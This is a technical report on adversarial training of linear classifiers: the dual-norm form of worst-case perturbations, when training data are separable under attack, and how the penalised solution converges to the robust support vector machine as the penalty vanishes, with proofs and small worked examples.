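# Adversarial training in over-parameterised models: vanishing regularisation and the robust support vector machine

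## Adversarial training of a linear classifier

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberately harmful changes to an input do not change the classifier's output. The learner fits the worst version of each training example that an attacker could produce within some limit. The method developed in image recognition, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a change too small to see could make a neural network misclassify an image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the form that most later work uses, with an inner maximisation over changes to the data and an outer minimisation over the model's parameters.

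The theory starts with linear classifiers because the inner problem then has a short closed-form solution. Practitioners training deep networks have no such formula and approximate the solution with a few gradient steps.

### The linear rule and its losses

The training set has n examples. Each consists of an input xᵢ, a vector of d numbers, and a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1 (for example, +1 for a handwritten 3 and −1 for a 7). A linear classifier has one weight per coordinate, and its prediction is the sign of the score w·x, the sum of each coordinate times its weight. The prediction is right when y(w·x) is positive, and the larger that product, the further the score is from changing sign.

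The number of mistakes jumps as w moves, which makes it awkward to minimise. The usual stand-in is a convex function ℓ(t) of t = y(w·x) that falls, or at least never rises, as t grows. Three choices are common:

- logistic loss, ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t))
- exponential loss, ℓ(t) = e^(−t)
- hinge loss, ℓ(t) = max(0, 1 − t)

The logistic and exponential losses never reach zero, however large t is. The hinge loss reaches zero at t = 1 and stays there.

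Ordinary training minimises the sum of ℓ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) over the examples, often with a penalty λ‖w‖₂² added, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w and λ ≥ 0 is the penalty weight.

### The worst perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ that an attacker adds to x in order to raise the loss. The attacker may use any δ whose size, in a chosen attack norm, is at most the attack radius ε. Under an ℓ∞ attack every coordinate can move by up to ε, independently of the rest. Under an ℓ2 attack the whole vector of changes has Euclidean length at most ε. Robust empirical risk minimisation, the formal name for adversarial training, is then the problem

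minimise over w:  Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) )  +  λ‖w‖₂²

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Linear Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis) analyses exactly this problem, and *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) allows other convex penalties in place of the squared length. Taheri and colleagues write r for λ, m for the number of examples and n for the dimension. Some authors average over the examples instead of summing, which only rescales λ.

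To solve the inner problem, fix w and one example. The perturbation enters the loss only through

y w·(x + δ) = y(w·x) + y(w·δ).

Because ℓ never rises as its argument grows, the smallest argument gives the largest loss, whichever of the three losses is in use. So the attacker should make y(w·δ) as negative as the radius permits. Hölder's inequality limits how far this can go: |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ ‖w‖∗. Here ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm, the largest inner product of w with a vector of attack norm 1. By that definition some δ of size ε attains the limit, and choosing its sign to oppose y makes the product negative. The minimum of y(w·δ) is therefore −ε‖w‖∗, and

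max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( y w·(x + δ) ) = ℓ( y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗ ).

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use the same approach. The min-max problem is now a convex minimisation. The term ε‖w‖∗ does not depend on the example, so every training point loses the same amount of score.

For an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm is also the ℓ2 norm. The worst perturbation is δ = −εy w/‖w‖₂, a step straight towards the decision boundary, and the loss becomes ℓ(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₂). For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. Each coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction that reduces y(w·x), so δⱼ = −εy sign(wⱼ), and the loss becomes ℓ(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁).

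For example, with weights w = (1.6, 0.8), the input x = (1/2, 1/4) with label +1 has a clean score of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and a logistic loss of 0.313. For ε = 1/4, the worst ℓ2 perturbation is about (−0.224, −0.112), which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂ ≈ 0.447, to 0.553, and raises the loss to 0.454. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation is (−1/4, −1/4), which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.6, to 0.4, and raises the loss to 0.513.

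The two attacks differ little with two coordinates but much more with many. If the weights have average size m in d dimensions, an ℓ∞ attack shifts the score by εmd, which grows with the dimension even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why linear models are so easy to fool. They trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% after an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.25, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

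### Standard error and robust error

The MNIST example requires two measures of error. The standard error of w is the probability that y(w·x) is not positive on a fresh, unaltered input. The robust error is the error rate after the attacker has made the worst allowed change to each fresh input. By the same dual-norm argument, this is the probability that y(w·x) is at most ε‖w‖∗, with ties counted as mistakes.

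Vilucchio and colleagues split the robust error into the standard error plus a boundary error, the probability that the classifier gets an input right but the attacker can still push it across the boundary. In the MNIST case, boundary error made up 97.4 of the 99 percentage points of robust error. The radius can differ between training and testing, and Taheri and colleagues use a separate symbol for each, but this report uses ε for both unless stated otherwise.

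### A norm inside the loss

The ℓ∞ problem closely resembles logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, but the norm appears in a different place. Adversarial training puts it inside the loss, whereas an ordinary penalty is added outside, as in Σ ℓ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) + λ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed this, describing the ℓ1 term as "subtracted off the model's activation" and warning that it can fade away during training.

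The derivative shows why. On each example, the norm term penalises w with weight ε times −ℓ′(t), where t is now the attacked score y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗. For the logistic loss, −ℓ′(t) = 1/(1 + e^t), which is close to 1 on a badly misclassified example, where the loss is nearly a straight line, and close to 0 on one that the classifier gets right by a large margin. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) says that the term behaves like an added ℓ1 penalty in the straight-line region, and reports that training at a moderate radius such as 0.25 spends much of its time there. The penalty is not guaranteed to fade. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the model cannot fit the attacked data, adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

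A two-point dataset shows that the norm can keep the weights finite when it is added outside the loss, but not when it is inside. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses the points (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε = 1/4. For weights w = c(4, 0) with c > 0, both points have clean score 2c and ε‖w‖₁ = c, so the adversarial logistic loss is 2 log(1 + e^(−c)), which falls towards zero as c grows. With the same norm outside the loss, the objective is 2 log(1 + e^(−2c)) + c, which is smallest near c = 0.55 and then increases.

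Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that, for the exponential loss, the difference disappears when ε is too large for any w to classify all the attacked points correctly. Adversarial training then has a unique finite solution, and clean training with some multiple of ‖w‖∗ added outside the loss has the same solution. For smaller ε, adversarial training has no finite solution.

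*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) showed that worst-case training with the hinge loss can equal ordinary training plus a norm outside the loss. This equivalence can mislead when applied to adversarial training, because it assumes that the attacker has one budget for the whole sample, while in adversarial training the attacker has a full budget for each example. With a single shared budget, as long as some example is on the wrong side of the boundary, using the entire budget on it raises the total loss by exactly ε‖w‖∗, and no other way of dividing the budget raises it more.

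### The support vector machine and its robust version

If one w classifies every training example correctly, infinitely many do. The classic way to choose among them is the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), which takes the w of length 1 that maximises the smallest yᵢ(w·xᵢ). This smallest value is the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

An equivalent form of the rule is to find the shortest w with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i. *Iterative regularization in classification via hinge loss diagonal descent* (Apidopoulos, Poggio and colleagues, 2022) proves the equivalence. Dividing a unit vector with margin M by M gives a vector of length 1/M that just meets the constraints, so the largest margin corresponds to the shortest vector.

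The robust version puts the attacked score in place of the clean one. For w of length 1, the robust margin is the smallest value over the training set of

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗.

Data are robustly separable if some w has a positive robust margin. Following Li and colleagues, the robust SVM is the solution of

minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗ ≥ 1 for every i.

Doubling w also doubles ‖w‖∗, so the rescaling argument still applies, and the direction of the robust SVM has the largest robust margin. Geometrically, the robust SVM is the ordinary SVM trained on every point within distance ε of each example, measured in the attack norm. For an ℓ∞ attack, these points form a cube around each example.

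This definition uses two norms. The constraint contains the dual of the attack norm, while the objective contains the Euclidean norm, which comes from the penalty λ‖w‖₂² whatever the attack norm. When the attack is also Euclidean, ‖w‖∗ equals 1 for every unit vector w, so the robust margin is the ordinary margin minus ε, and the robust SVM points in the same direction as the ordinary one.

Training against an ℓ∞ attack can change the classifier's direction. On the two points from Feng and Paudice, the ordinary SVM is (1.6, 0.8), and the robust SVM for ℓ∞ attacks of radius 1/4 is (4, 0). Scaled to length 1, they compare as follows.

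| Direction | Ordinary margin | Robust margin, ℓ2, ε = 1/4 | Robust margin, ℓ∞, ε = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.894, 0.447), ordinary SVM | 0.559 | 0.309 | 0.224 |
| (1, 0), robust SVM for ℓ∞ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The first point, whose second coordinate is 1/4, illustrates the reason. An attack of radius 1/4 can reduce that coordinate to zero, so positive weight on it gives no protection there and adds to the length of the weight vector. More generally, Li and colleagues show that the robust SVM has the same direction as the w that minimises ‖w‖₂ + η‖w‖∗ subject to the clean constraints yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1, for some η that depends on ε. For an ℓ∞ attack, ‖w‖∗ is the ℓ1 norm, which favours weight vectors with many zeros.

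### What a perfect fit does to the weights

A model is over-parameterised when it has enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly. A linear classifier can do this when the inputs are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are examples, because the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ then have a solution, and that solution separates the data. Robust separability is a stronger condition. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi define it as the existence of a w with every yᵢ(w·xᵢ) above 1 and ‖w‖∗ no greater than 1/ε. If the attack is strong enough, no such w exists.

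If the data are robustly separable and λ is zero, the logistic or exponential training loss has no minimiser. Multiplying any w with a positive robust margin by c > 1 multiplies every attacked score by c, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as c grows but never reaches it. The hinge loss does reach zero at finite w, but it does so across a whole region, which consists of exactly those w that satisfy the constraints of the robust SVM.

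Although the weights grow without bound, the standard and robust errors depend only on their direction, w/‖w‖₂. Scaling w by a constant c > 0 changes neither the sign of w·x nor whether y(w·x) exceeds ε‖w‖∗. The training loss does not determine this direction, since it can go to zero along every direction that robustly separates the data.

The loss alone does not select one solution, but the optimiser or the penalty can. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on clean separable data, with no penalty, converges in direction to the ordinary SVM. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of an optimiser to reach one solution among the many that fit. With a penalty, the objective has exactly one minimiser for any λ above zero. This minimiser has finite length, and we can follow its direction as λ shrinks.

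People train with little or no penalty partly because networks often do well on new data without one, as *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported. However, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, still find a gap in the existing explanations for this. Theory has also encouraged the practice. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, review results in which the best λ is zero or even negative for models with far more dimensions than examples.

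Those results concern the standard error. For the logistic loss under ℓ∞ attacks, Donhauser and colleagues use an earlier theorem to conclude that the direction of the penalised solution tends to that of the robust SVM as λ tends to 0. But they seriously doubt that the robust SVM is a good classifier, judged by its robust error, because in their experiments a λ above zero gave a lower robust error even when every training label was correct.

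## Testing whether the training data can be separated under attack

As the penalty λ goes to zero, the solution to adversarial training stays finite if the attack radius ε is larger than the margin of the clean training data in the attack norm. If ε is smaller than this margin, the weights grow without bound and only their direction can have a limit. A standard solver can compute the margin for the common attacks.

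### The margin in the attack norm

In the attack norm, the distance from a point x to the boundary w·x = 0 is |w·x|/‖w‖∗. The margin of a dataset in that norm is the largest distance that a boundary can keep from every example while classifying all of them correctly:

γ = max over ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1 of minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ).

For an ℓ2 attack this is the margin of the ordinary SVM. For other attacks it is a different number, and the best w is usually different too.

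The data are robustly separable exactly when ε < γ. If some w has yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗ > 0 for every i, dividing w by ‖w‖∗ gives a vector of dual norm 1 whose smallest score is above ε, so γ > ε. Conversely, if γ > ε, the w that attains γ has yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ > ε ≥ ε‖w‖∗ for every i, so the data are robustly separable. Since γ does not depend on ε, computing it once is enough to test separability at every radius.

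The dual norm determines what kind of program to solve. In all three cases below, the task is to maximise t subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ t for every i and the dual norm of w being at most 1.

- For an ℓ∞ attack the dual norm is ℓ1. Write w = u − v with all entries of u and v at least zero, and require the entries of u and v together to sum to at most 1. This is a linear program.
- For an ℓ1 attack the dual norm is ℓ∞, so each weight must lie between −1 and 1. This is also a linear program.
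- For an ℓ2 attack the constraint is ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, which makes the problem a second-order cone program.

Writing ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1 instead of ‖w‖∗ = 1 keeps the problem convex. If the clean data are separable, the best w still has dual norm exactly 1. If they are not, the solver returns t = 0, and no attack radius is small enough for the data to be separable under attack.

Li and colleagues name this margin after the attack norm, while Liang and Sur (2020), in *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers*, name it after the norm of the weights. Their "max-ℓ1-margin" is therefore the margin for ℓ∞ attacks. They study it because boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers, converges to the w that attains it. They compute it with a linear program on simulated samples of 400 examples.

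The margin also has a dual form, which gives a quick way to rule out separability. By the minimax theorem, γ equals the smallest attack norm of any weighted average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. So if some such average has attack norm at most ε, the data are not robustly separable. The plain average x̄ of the yᵢxᵢ is the easiest to try. By the same formula, the margin under ℓ∞ attacks can be smaller than the margin under ℓ2 attacks by a factor of up to √d, because a vector's ℓ∞ norm can be smaller than its ℓ2 norm by that factor.

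The solver returns the w that maximises the smallest score for a given dual norm. The robust SVM has the largest robust margin for a given Euclidean length, so the two generally differ unless the attack is ℓ2.

### Below, above and at the margin

For any w, the smallest attacked score is at most (γ − ε)‖w‖∗. The w that attains γ and all its positive multiples reach this bound. The three cases follow from the sign of γ − ε.

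When ε < γ, the data are robustly separable, so the logistic and exponential losses have infimum 0 and no minimiser.

When ε > γ, every w has some example whose attacked score is at most −(ε − γ)‖w‖∗. Long weight vectors therefore have a high loss, so the loss has a finite minimiser. Li and colleagues prove both cases for the exponential loss, but this argument also works for the logistic loss.

Their proposition does not cover ε = γ. In that case, at least one attacked score is at or below zero for every w, so the total loss cannot fall below ℓ(0), which is log 2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the exponential loss. Whether the loss attains its infimum depends on the data.

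A one-dimensional dataset of two examples, one with yx = 1 and the other with yx = 2, is enough to show all of this. The margin is 1 in every norm, since the norms agree in one dimension. Any negative w gives a higher loss than w = 0, and for w ≥ 0 the exponential loss is e^(−(1−ε)w) + e^(−(2−ε)w).

| ε | Loss for w ≥ 0 | Result of minimising it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | e^(−0.5w) + e^(−1.5w) | infimum 0, no minimiser |
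| 1 | 1 + e^(−w) | infimum 1, no minimiser |
| 1.25 | e^(0.25w) + e^(−0.75w) | minimum 1.75 at w = log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| 1.5 | e^(0.5w) + e^(−0.5w) | minimum 2 at w = 0 |

If we delete the second example and keep ε = 1, the loss equals 1 for every w ≥ 0. The infimum is then attained at infinitely many points.

In the last row of the table, where ε = 1.5, the best response to the attack is w = 0, which classifies nothing. This happens whenever ε is at least ‖x̄‖, the attack norm of the average x̄ of the yᵢxᵢ. For a small step w from zero, the loss changes by about −ℓ′(0)·n·(ε‖w‖∗ − w·x̄), which is non-negative for every w exactly when ‖x̄‖ ≤ ε. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi saw the same effect in their simulations and stop their accuracy curves at the radius where the trained model becomes zero. So adversarial training without a penalty gives a finite, non-zero classifier only for radii between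 γ and ‖x̄‖.

### The equivalent norm penalty

Above the margin, the equivalence with clean training plus a norm penalty comes from a property of the exponential loss. Write L(w) for the clean loss, the sum of e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ)). Every attacked score is lower by the same ε‖w‖∗, so the adversarial loss factorises into

e^(ε‖w‖∗) · L(w).

Minimising this is the same as minimising its logarithm, log L(w) + ε‖w‖∗, where the norm already stands outside. At a minimiser ŵ, the derivative of log L is that of L divided by L(ŵ). Multiplying the optimality condition by L(ŵ) therefore turns it into the condition for minimising L(w) + η‖w‖∗ with

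η = ε L(ŵ).

In the one-dimensional example at ε = 1.25, the clean loss at w = log 3 is 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9, so η = 5/9. The derivative of e^(−w) + e^(−2w) + (5/9)w at that point is −1/3 − 2/9 + 5/9 = 0, as expected.

The multiplier depends on the data as well as on the attack, and it can become very small. In the same example with ε = 1.01, just above the margin, the minimiser is w = log 99 ≈ 4.6 and η is about 0.01. As ε decreases to the margin, the weight diverges and the equivalent penalty vanishes.

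The factorisation is specific to the exponential loss. With the logistic loss, lowering every score by the same amount changes how much each example counts relative to the others, so the penalised clean problem generally has a different solution. Uniqueness of the minimiser, which Li and colleagues assert without conditions, can fail under ℓ∞ attacks when two input coordinates are identical. Weight can then move from one coordinate to the other without changing any score or the ℓ1 norm, as long as both weights keep the same sign. This failure is fairly harmless because the exponential loss is strictly convex, so each training example has the same attacked score under every minimiser.

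### The older result for support vector machines

*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* shows that robust training with the hinge loss is equivalent to norm regularisation when the whole sample shares one perturbation budget c. The norm's multiplier is c itself, so it does not depend on the data. But the theorem assumes that the clean training data are not separable, which rules out most over-parameterised problems.

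The proof needs this assumption because it uses the whole attack budget on a misclassified example. If w gives every example a score above 1, part of the attack lowers a score without raising the hinge loss. In the earlier case of two examples on the line, with w = 2 and c = 0.5, the clean scores are 2 and 4. The most damaging attack lowers the first to 1, where the hinge loss is still zero, yet the formula adds a penalty of c|w| = 1. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor point out in their paper that with some kernels, such as the Gaussian, the data are always separable in the feature space. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst case.

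They preferred the shared budget because giving each of n examples its own budget c allows a total perturbation of nc, which they thought made the resulting classifier too conservative. That is reasonable if the perturbation is noise in the training set. But adversarial training is meant to prepare for an attacker who can alter each future input separately, so a budget for each example is the natural choice.

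The training problem has no finite solution when the attack is weak (ε < γ). Someone who relied on the older equivalence would expect a finite solution at every radius and would consider stronger attacks the dangerous case for training.

### Two Gaussian classes

The solver can determine whether a given dataset is robustly separable, and theory can predict this in advance from the number of examples n and the dimension d. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi do so for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. Their model is x = yμ + z, where in the simplest version the noise z has independent standard normal entries. As n and d go to infinity with their ratio fixed, the probability that the data are robustly separable tends to 1 if n/d is below a threshold and to 0 if it is above. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi believe this is the first such result for attacked data.

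Their general formula for the threshold is

max over α ≥ 0 and θ of  ω(α, θ)² / E[(1 − Vθ + √(α² + θ²) g)₊²],

where V is the length of μ, g is a standard normal variable, and₊ replaces negative values by zero. It uses the restated form of separability, in which every clean score must exceed 1 while ‖w‖∗ stays at or below 1/ε.

A candidate w has component θ along μ, and the rest of it, perpendicular to μ, has length α. If w is chosen without looking at the data, the clean score is normal with mean Vθ and standard deviation √(α² + θ²). The denominator is therefore the mean squared shortfall, where the shortfall is the amount by which a score falls below the required value of 1.

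The numerator measures how far the learner can reduce those shortfalls by fitting w to the noise in this sample. The constraints allow any perpendicular part of length at most α that keeps the dual norm of the whole w at or below 1/ε. The width ω is how far the set of allowed parts extends in a random direction of length 1, averaged over directions. With no attack, ω equals α. An attack shrinks the set and so lowers the threshold. The data are separable if some pair (α, θ) makes d·ω² larger than n times the mean squared shortfall. The proof uses the convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT), which replaces an optimisation over the random data matrix with a simpler one.

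The paper prints the general formula with a minimum, which must be a slip for a maximum. Setting α = 0 makes the width zero, so the minimum would be zero for any data, and the threshold would never allow separability. The proof needs only one pair (α, θ) that works, and the paper's special cases use a maximum.

For ℓ2 attacks the width has a simple form, and it is best to use the whole budget, ‖w‖₂ = 1/ε. Writing ρ for the cosine of the angle between w and μ, the paper's formula becomes

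threshold on n/d = max over ρ of  (1 − ρ²) / E[(ε − ρV + g)₊²].

Pointing w towards μ raises the average score and shrinks the denominator, but it leaves less of w's length for fitting the noise. The numerator, 1 − ρ², is the share of squared length that remains for fitting the noise.

A first check is the case V = 0 and ε = 0, where the classes coincide and the labels are random. The best ρ is 0, the denominator is E[(g)₊²] = 1/2, and the threshold is 2 examples per dimension. This agrees with a classical result of Cover, which Montanari, Ruan and colleagues cite for the same case in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019). For V = 1 with no attack, the ratio is largest near ρ = 0.61, where it is 0.628/0.1697 = 3.70.

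| ℓ2 attack radius ε | Threshold on n/d, V = 1 | Best ρ, V = 1 | Threshold on n/d, V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In 1,000 dimensions, a linear classifier can typically separate up to about 3,700 clean examples, but only about 720 under an attack of radius 1. In the last column, ε stays fixed but the classes no longer differ, so the labels are random. The paper expresses ε as a multiple of the length of μ, which would make the attack vanish along with V. At radius 1, the classifier can separate 0.52 examples per dimension with random labels, compared with 0.72 when the classes differ, so most of its capacity to separate attacked data comes from fitting noise.

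Robustly separable training data therefore does not guarantee robustness on fresh inputs. With V = 1 and ε = 1, the attacker can move a class mean to the origin, and every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 50% on fresh inputs. Yet 500 training examples in 1,000 dimensions are robustly separable with high probability, and adversarial training on them can drive the loss towards zero.

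For ℓ∞ attacks, the radius has to shrink as the dimension d grows for the threshold to be meaningful. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 spread over d coordinates has an ℓ1 norm of order √d, so an attack of fixed radius could shift scores by order √d, while the scores themselves stay of order 1. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi therefore use a radius of ε₀/√d in their ℓ∞ simulations. The threshold also depends on how the entries of μ are distributed, because the ℓ1 norm, unlike the Euclidean norm, changes when the coordinate axes rotate. The threshold has no formula as short as the one for ℓ2, but the width still reduces to an optimisation over a few scalars.

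### Labels from a generalised linear model

A generalised linear model generates the label from the input, whereas in the Gaussian mixture the label comes first and shifts the input. The input x is Gaussian with mean zero, and the label is +1 with a probability that depends on w⋆·x, where w⋆ is the true weight vector. Logistic regression is the best-known example. Earlier work had established a separability threshold on n/d for clean data from such models. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, conjectured that a threshold also exists under attack and depends on ε, the function that produces the labels, and the distribution of the true weights and input variances. They noted that it could not exceed the clean threshold and would fall as ε grows. They thought their methods could prove the conjecture, but left that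 to future work.

The conjecture matters for their formulas, which predict the error of adversarial training with a positive penalty λ. They expect the formulas to have a solution at λ = 0 only above the threshold, because below it the quantities the formulas describe, such as the length of w, are infinite.

Two results about clean data already go most of the way to a proof, although neither mentions attacks. Montanari and colleagues prove that the largest ℓ2 margin in a generalised linear model converges to a fixed number, which depends on n/d and on the model. Since the data are robustly separable exactly when ε is below the margin, they are separable with high probability if ε is below that limit, and not if it is above. Extra examples can only lower the margin, so the limit cannot rise with n/d. The threshold for ℓ2 attacks is then the value of n/d at which the limit falls to ε. (If the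 limit stayed flat at exactly ε over some range, the theorem would not decide that range.)

Liang and Sur give the corresponding result for ℓ∞ attacks. They show that the relevant margin, multiplied by √d, converges to a constant, which is the scaling needed for an attack radius of ε₀/√d. The constant comes from a system of equations that is easy to solve numerically. They also extend the analysis to weight norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2, which are dual to attack norms between ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

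The conjecture therefore follows from known theorems for the two most common attacks, under the assumptions of those theorems. These assumptions exclude some of the cases Taheri and colleagues had in mind. The theorem of Montanari and colleagues requires noisy labels, so it does not cover labels given by the sign of w⋆·x. The main ℓ∞ result requires uncorrelated input coordinates, with an extension to low-rank correlations. Neither theorem covers ℓ1 attacks on a generalised linear model, although Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi treat ℓ1 attacks on the Gaussian mixture.

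## What the penalised solution tends to as the penalty vanishes

On robustly separable data, the norm of the penalised solution grows without bound as λ tends to zero, but its direction converges. With the logistic or exponential loss and the penalty λ‖w‖₂², it converges to the direction of the robust SVM.

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved this result for clean data in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*. Their companion paper, *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (2004), treats weights limited by the ℓ1 norm. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) later used the limit to work out where gradient descent ends up on clean data, in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*. Donhauser and colleagues rely on the limit for attacked data, and remark in a footnote that the extension to ε > 0 is straightforward. They are right, because the proof uses only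 two properties of the scores, and attacked scores have both.

### The theorem and its proof

Let qᵢ(w) = yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗ be the attacked score of example i, and let m(w) be the smallest of these scores over the training set. Let M be the largest robust margin, the maximum of m(w) over all w of Euclidean length 1, and let u be the vector that attains it. The robust SVM is ŵ = u/M. Let w_λ be the minimiser of Σᵢ ℓ(qᵢ(w)) + λ‖w‖₂².

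**Theorem.** If M > 0 and ℓ is the logistic or the exponential loss, then w_λ/‖w_λ‖₂ tends to u as λ tends to 0.

The training set stays fixed here while λ shrinks. If n and d grow as well, the order of the limits needs separate care.

Multiplying w by c > 0 multiplies every attacked score by c. Each score is a linear function of w minus a norm, so it is concave in w, and so is the smallest score, m(w). Scaling and concavity together give m(v + w) ≥ m(v) + m(w) for any v and w. Concavity of the scores also makes the training loss convex, and adding the penalty makes the objective strictly convex, so w_λ is unique.

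*The weights diverge.* The vector cu, with c = λ^(−1/4), has penalty λc² = √λ and loss at most nℓ(cM), both of which go to zero with λ. Since w_λ minimises the sum of loss and penalty, its training loss also goes to zero. The logistic and exponential losses are positive at every finite score, so this can happen only if the length of w_λ goes to infinity.

*Comparison at equal length.* Let R = ‖w_λ‖₂ and compare w_λ with Ru, which has the same length and therefore the same penalty. Since w_λ minimises the sum of loss and penalty, its loss is no greater than that of Ru. For the exponential loss this gives

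e^(−m(w_λ)) ≤ Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ(w_λ)) ≤ Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ(Ru)) ≤ n e^(−RM).

The first inequality keeps only the largest term of the sum, and the last holds because every attacked score of Ru is at least RM. Taking logarithms and dividing by R,

m(w_λ)/R ≥ M − log(n)/R.

The left side is the robust margin of the penalised solution. It falls short of the best possible value by at most log(n)/‖w_λ‖₂, which goes to zero.

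*From margin to direction.* Let v = w_λ/R, and let s be the shortfall M − m(v). Then m(u + v) ≥ m(u) + m(v) = 2M − s. But no vector has a smallest score above M times its length, so m(u + v) ≤ M‖u + v‖₂. Hence ‖u + v‖₂ ≥ 2 − s/M. For unit vectors ‖u − v‖₂² = 4 − ‖u + v‖₂², and so

‖u − v‖₂² ≤ 4s/M ≤ 4 log(n) / (M‖w_λ‖₂).

This completes the proof for the exponential loss. It also shows that u is unique, since a second maximiser would have s = 0. For the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−t)) lies between 0.69e^(−t) and e^(−t) when t is positive. Once λ is small enough for every attacked score to be positive, the same steps work with log(n) + 0.37 in place of log(n).

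Rosset and colleagues argue by contradiction and do not obtain a rate of convergence. They suppose that the direction of the penalised solution tends to a vector with a smaller margin than the maximum, and show that the maximum-margin separator, scaled up to the same norm as the solution, has a lower loss once the penalty is small enough.

### How small λ has to be

The bound depends on the length of w_λ, which grows very slowly. Since w_λ minimises the objective along its own ray, the derivative with respect to rescaling it is zero. For the exponential loss, that condition is

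Σᵢ qᵢ e^(−qᵢ) = 2λR².

The smallest score lies between MR − log(n) and MR. Once it exceeds 1, the left side lies between MR e^(−MR) and n² MR e^(−MR). Taking logarithms, MR + log R differs from log(1/λ) by an amount that lies between log(M/2) and log(n²M/2), whatever the value of λ. To leading order, then,

‖w_λ‖₂ ≈ log(1/λ) / M.

Substituting this into the bound on the direction cancels M and leaves roughly 4 log(n)/log(1/λ). Halving the bound requires squaring λ. With 1,000 examples and λ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 2, the squared distance between two unit vectors at right angles, so it places almost no constraint on the direction. Reducing it to 0.01, an angle of about 6 degrees, would require a λ near 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive number that double precision can represent.

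This is a worst-case bound, and results on real datasets can be much better. But it means a λ that looks negligible may still give a classifier noticeably different from the robust SVM.

### Two training points

The dataset from Feng and Paudice, with inputs (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2) both labelled +1, is small enough to follow the whole path under an ℓ∞ attack. For weights (a, b) with both entries at least zero, the attacked scores are

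q₁ = (1/2 − ε)a + (1/4 − ε)b and q₂ = (1/2 − ε)(a + b).

The first is never larger than the second, so it determines the robust margin. If ε is below 1/4, both of its coefficients are positive, and the best unit vector points along the coefficient vector (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε). If ε lies between 1/4 and 1/2, any nonzero weight on the second coordinate lowers q₁, so the best direction is (1, 0). At ε = 1/2 the data stop being robustly separable.

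| ℓ∞ attack radius ε | Limit direction, scaled to length 1 | Angle from the first axis | Robust margin M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.894, 0.447) | 26.6° | 0.559 |
| 0.1 | (0.936, 0.351) | 20.6° | 0.427 |
| 0.2 | (0.986, 0.164) | 9.5° | 0.304 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.100 |
| 0.5 or more | none, since w = 0 | | |

The last row follows from the result that the trained weights are zero whenever ε is at least the attack norm of the average example. That average is (1/2, 3/8), and its ℓ∞ norm is 1/2, the same as γ. So on this dataset, logistic training without a penalty gives weights that diverge when ε is below 1/2 and weights that are zero otherwise, and no radius gives a finite, non-zero classifier.

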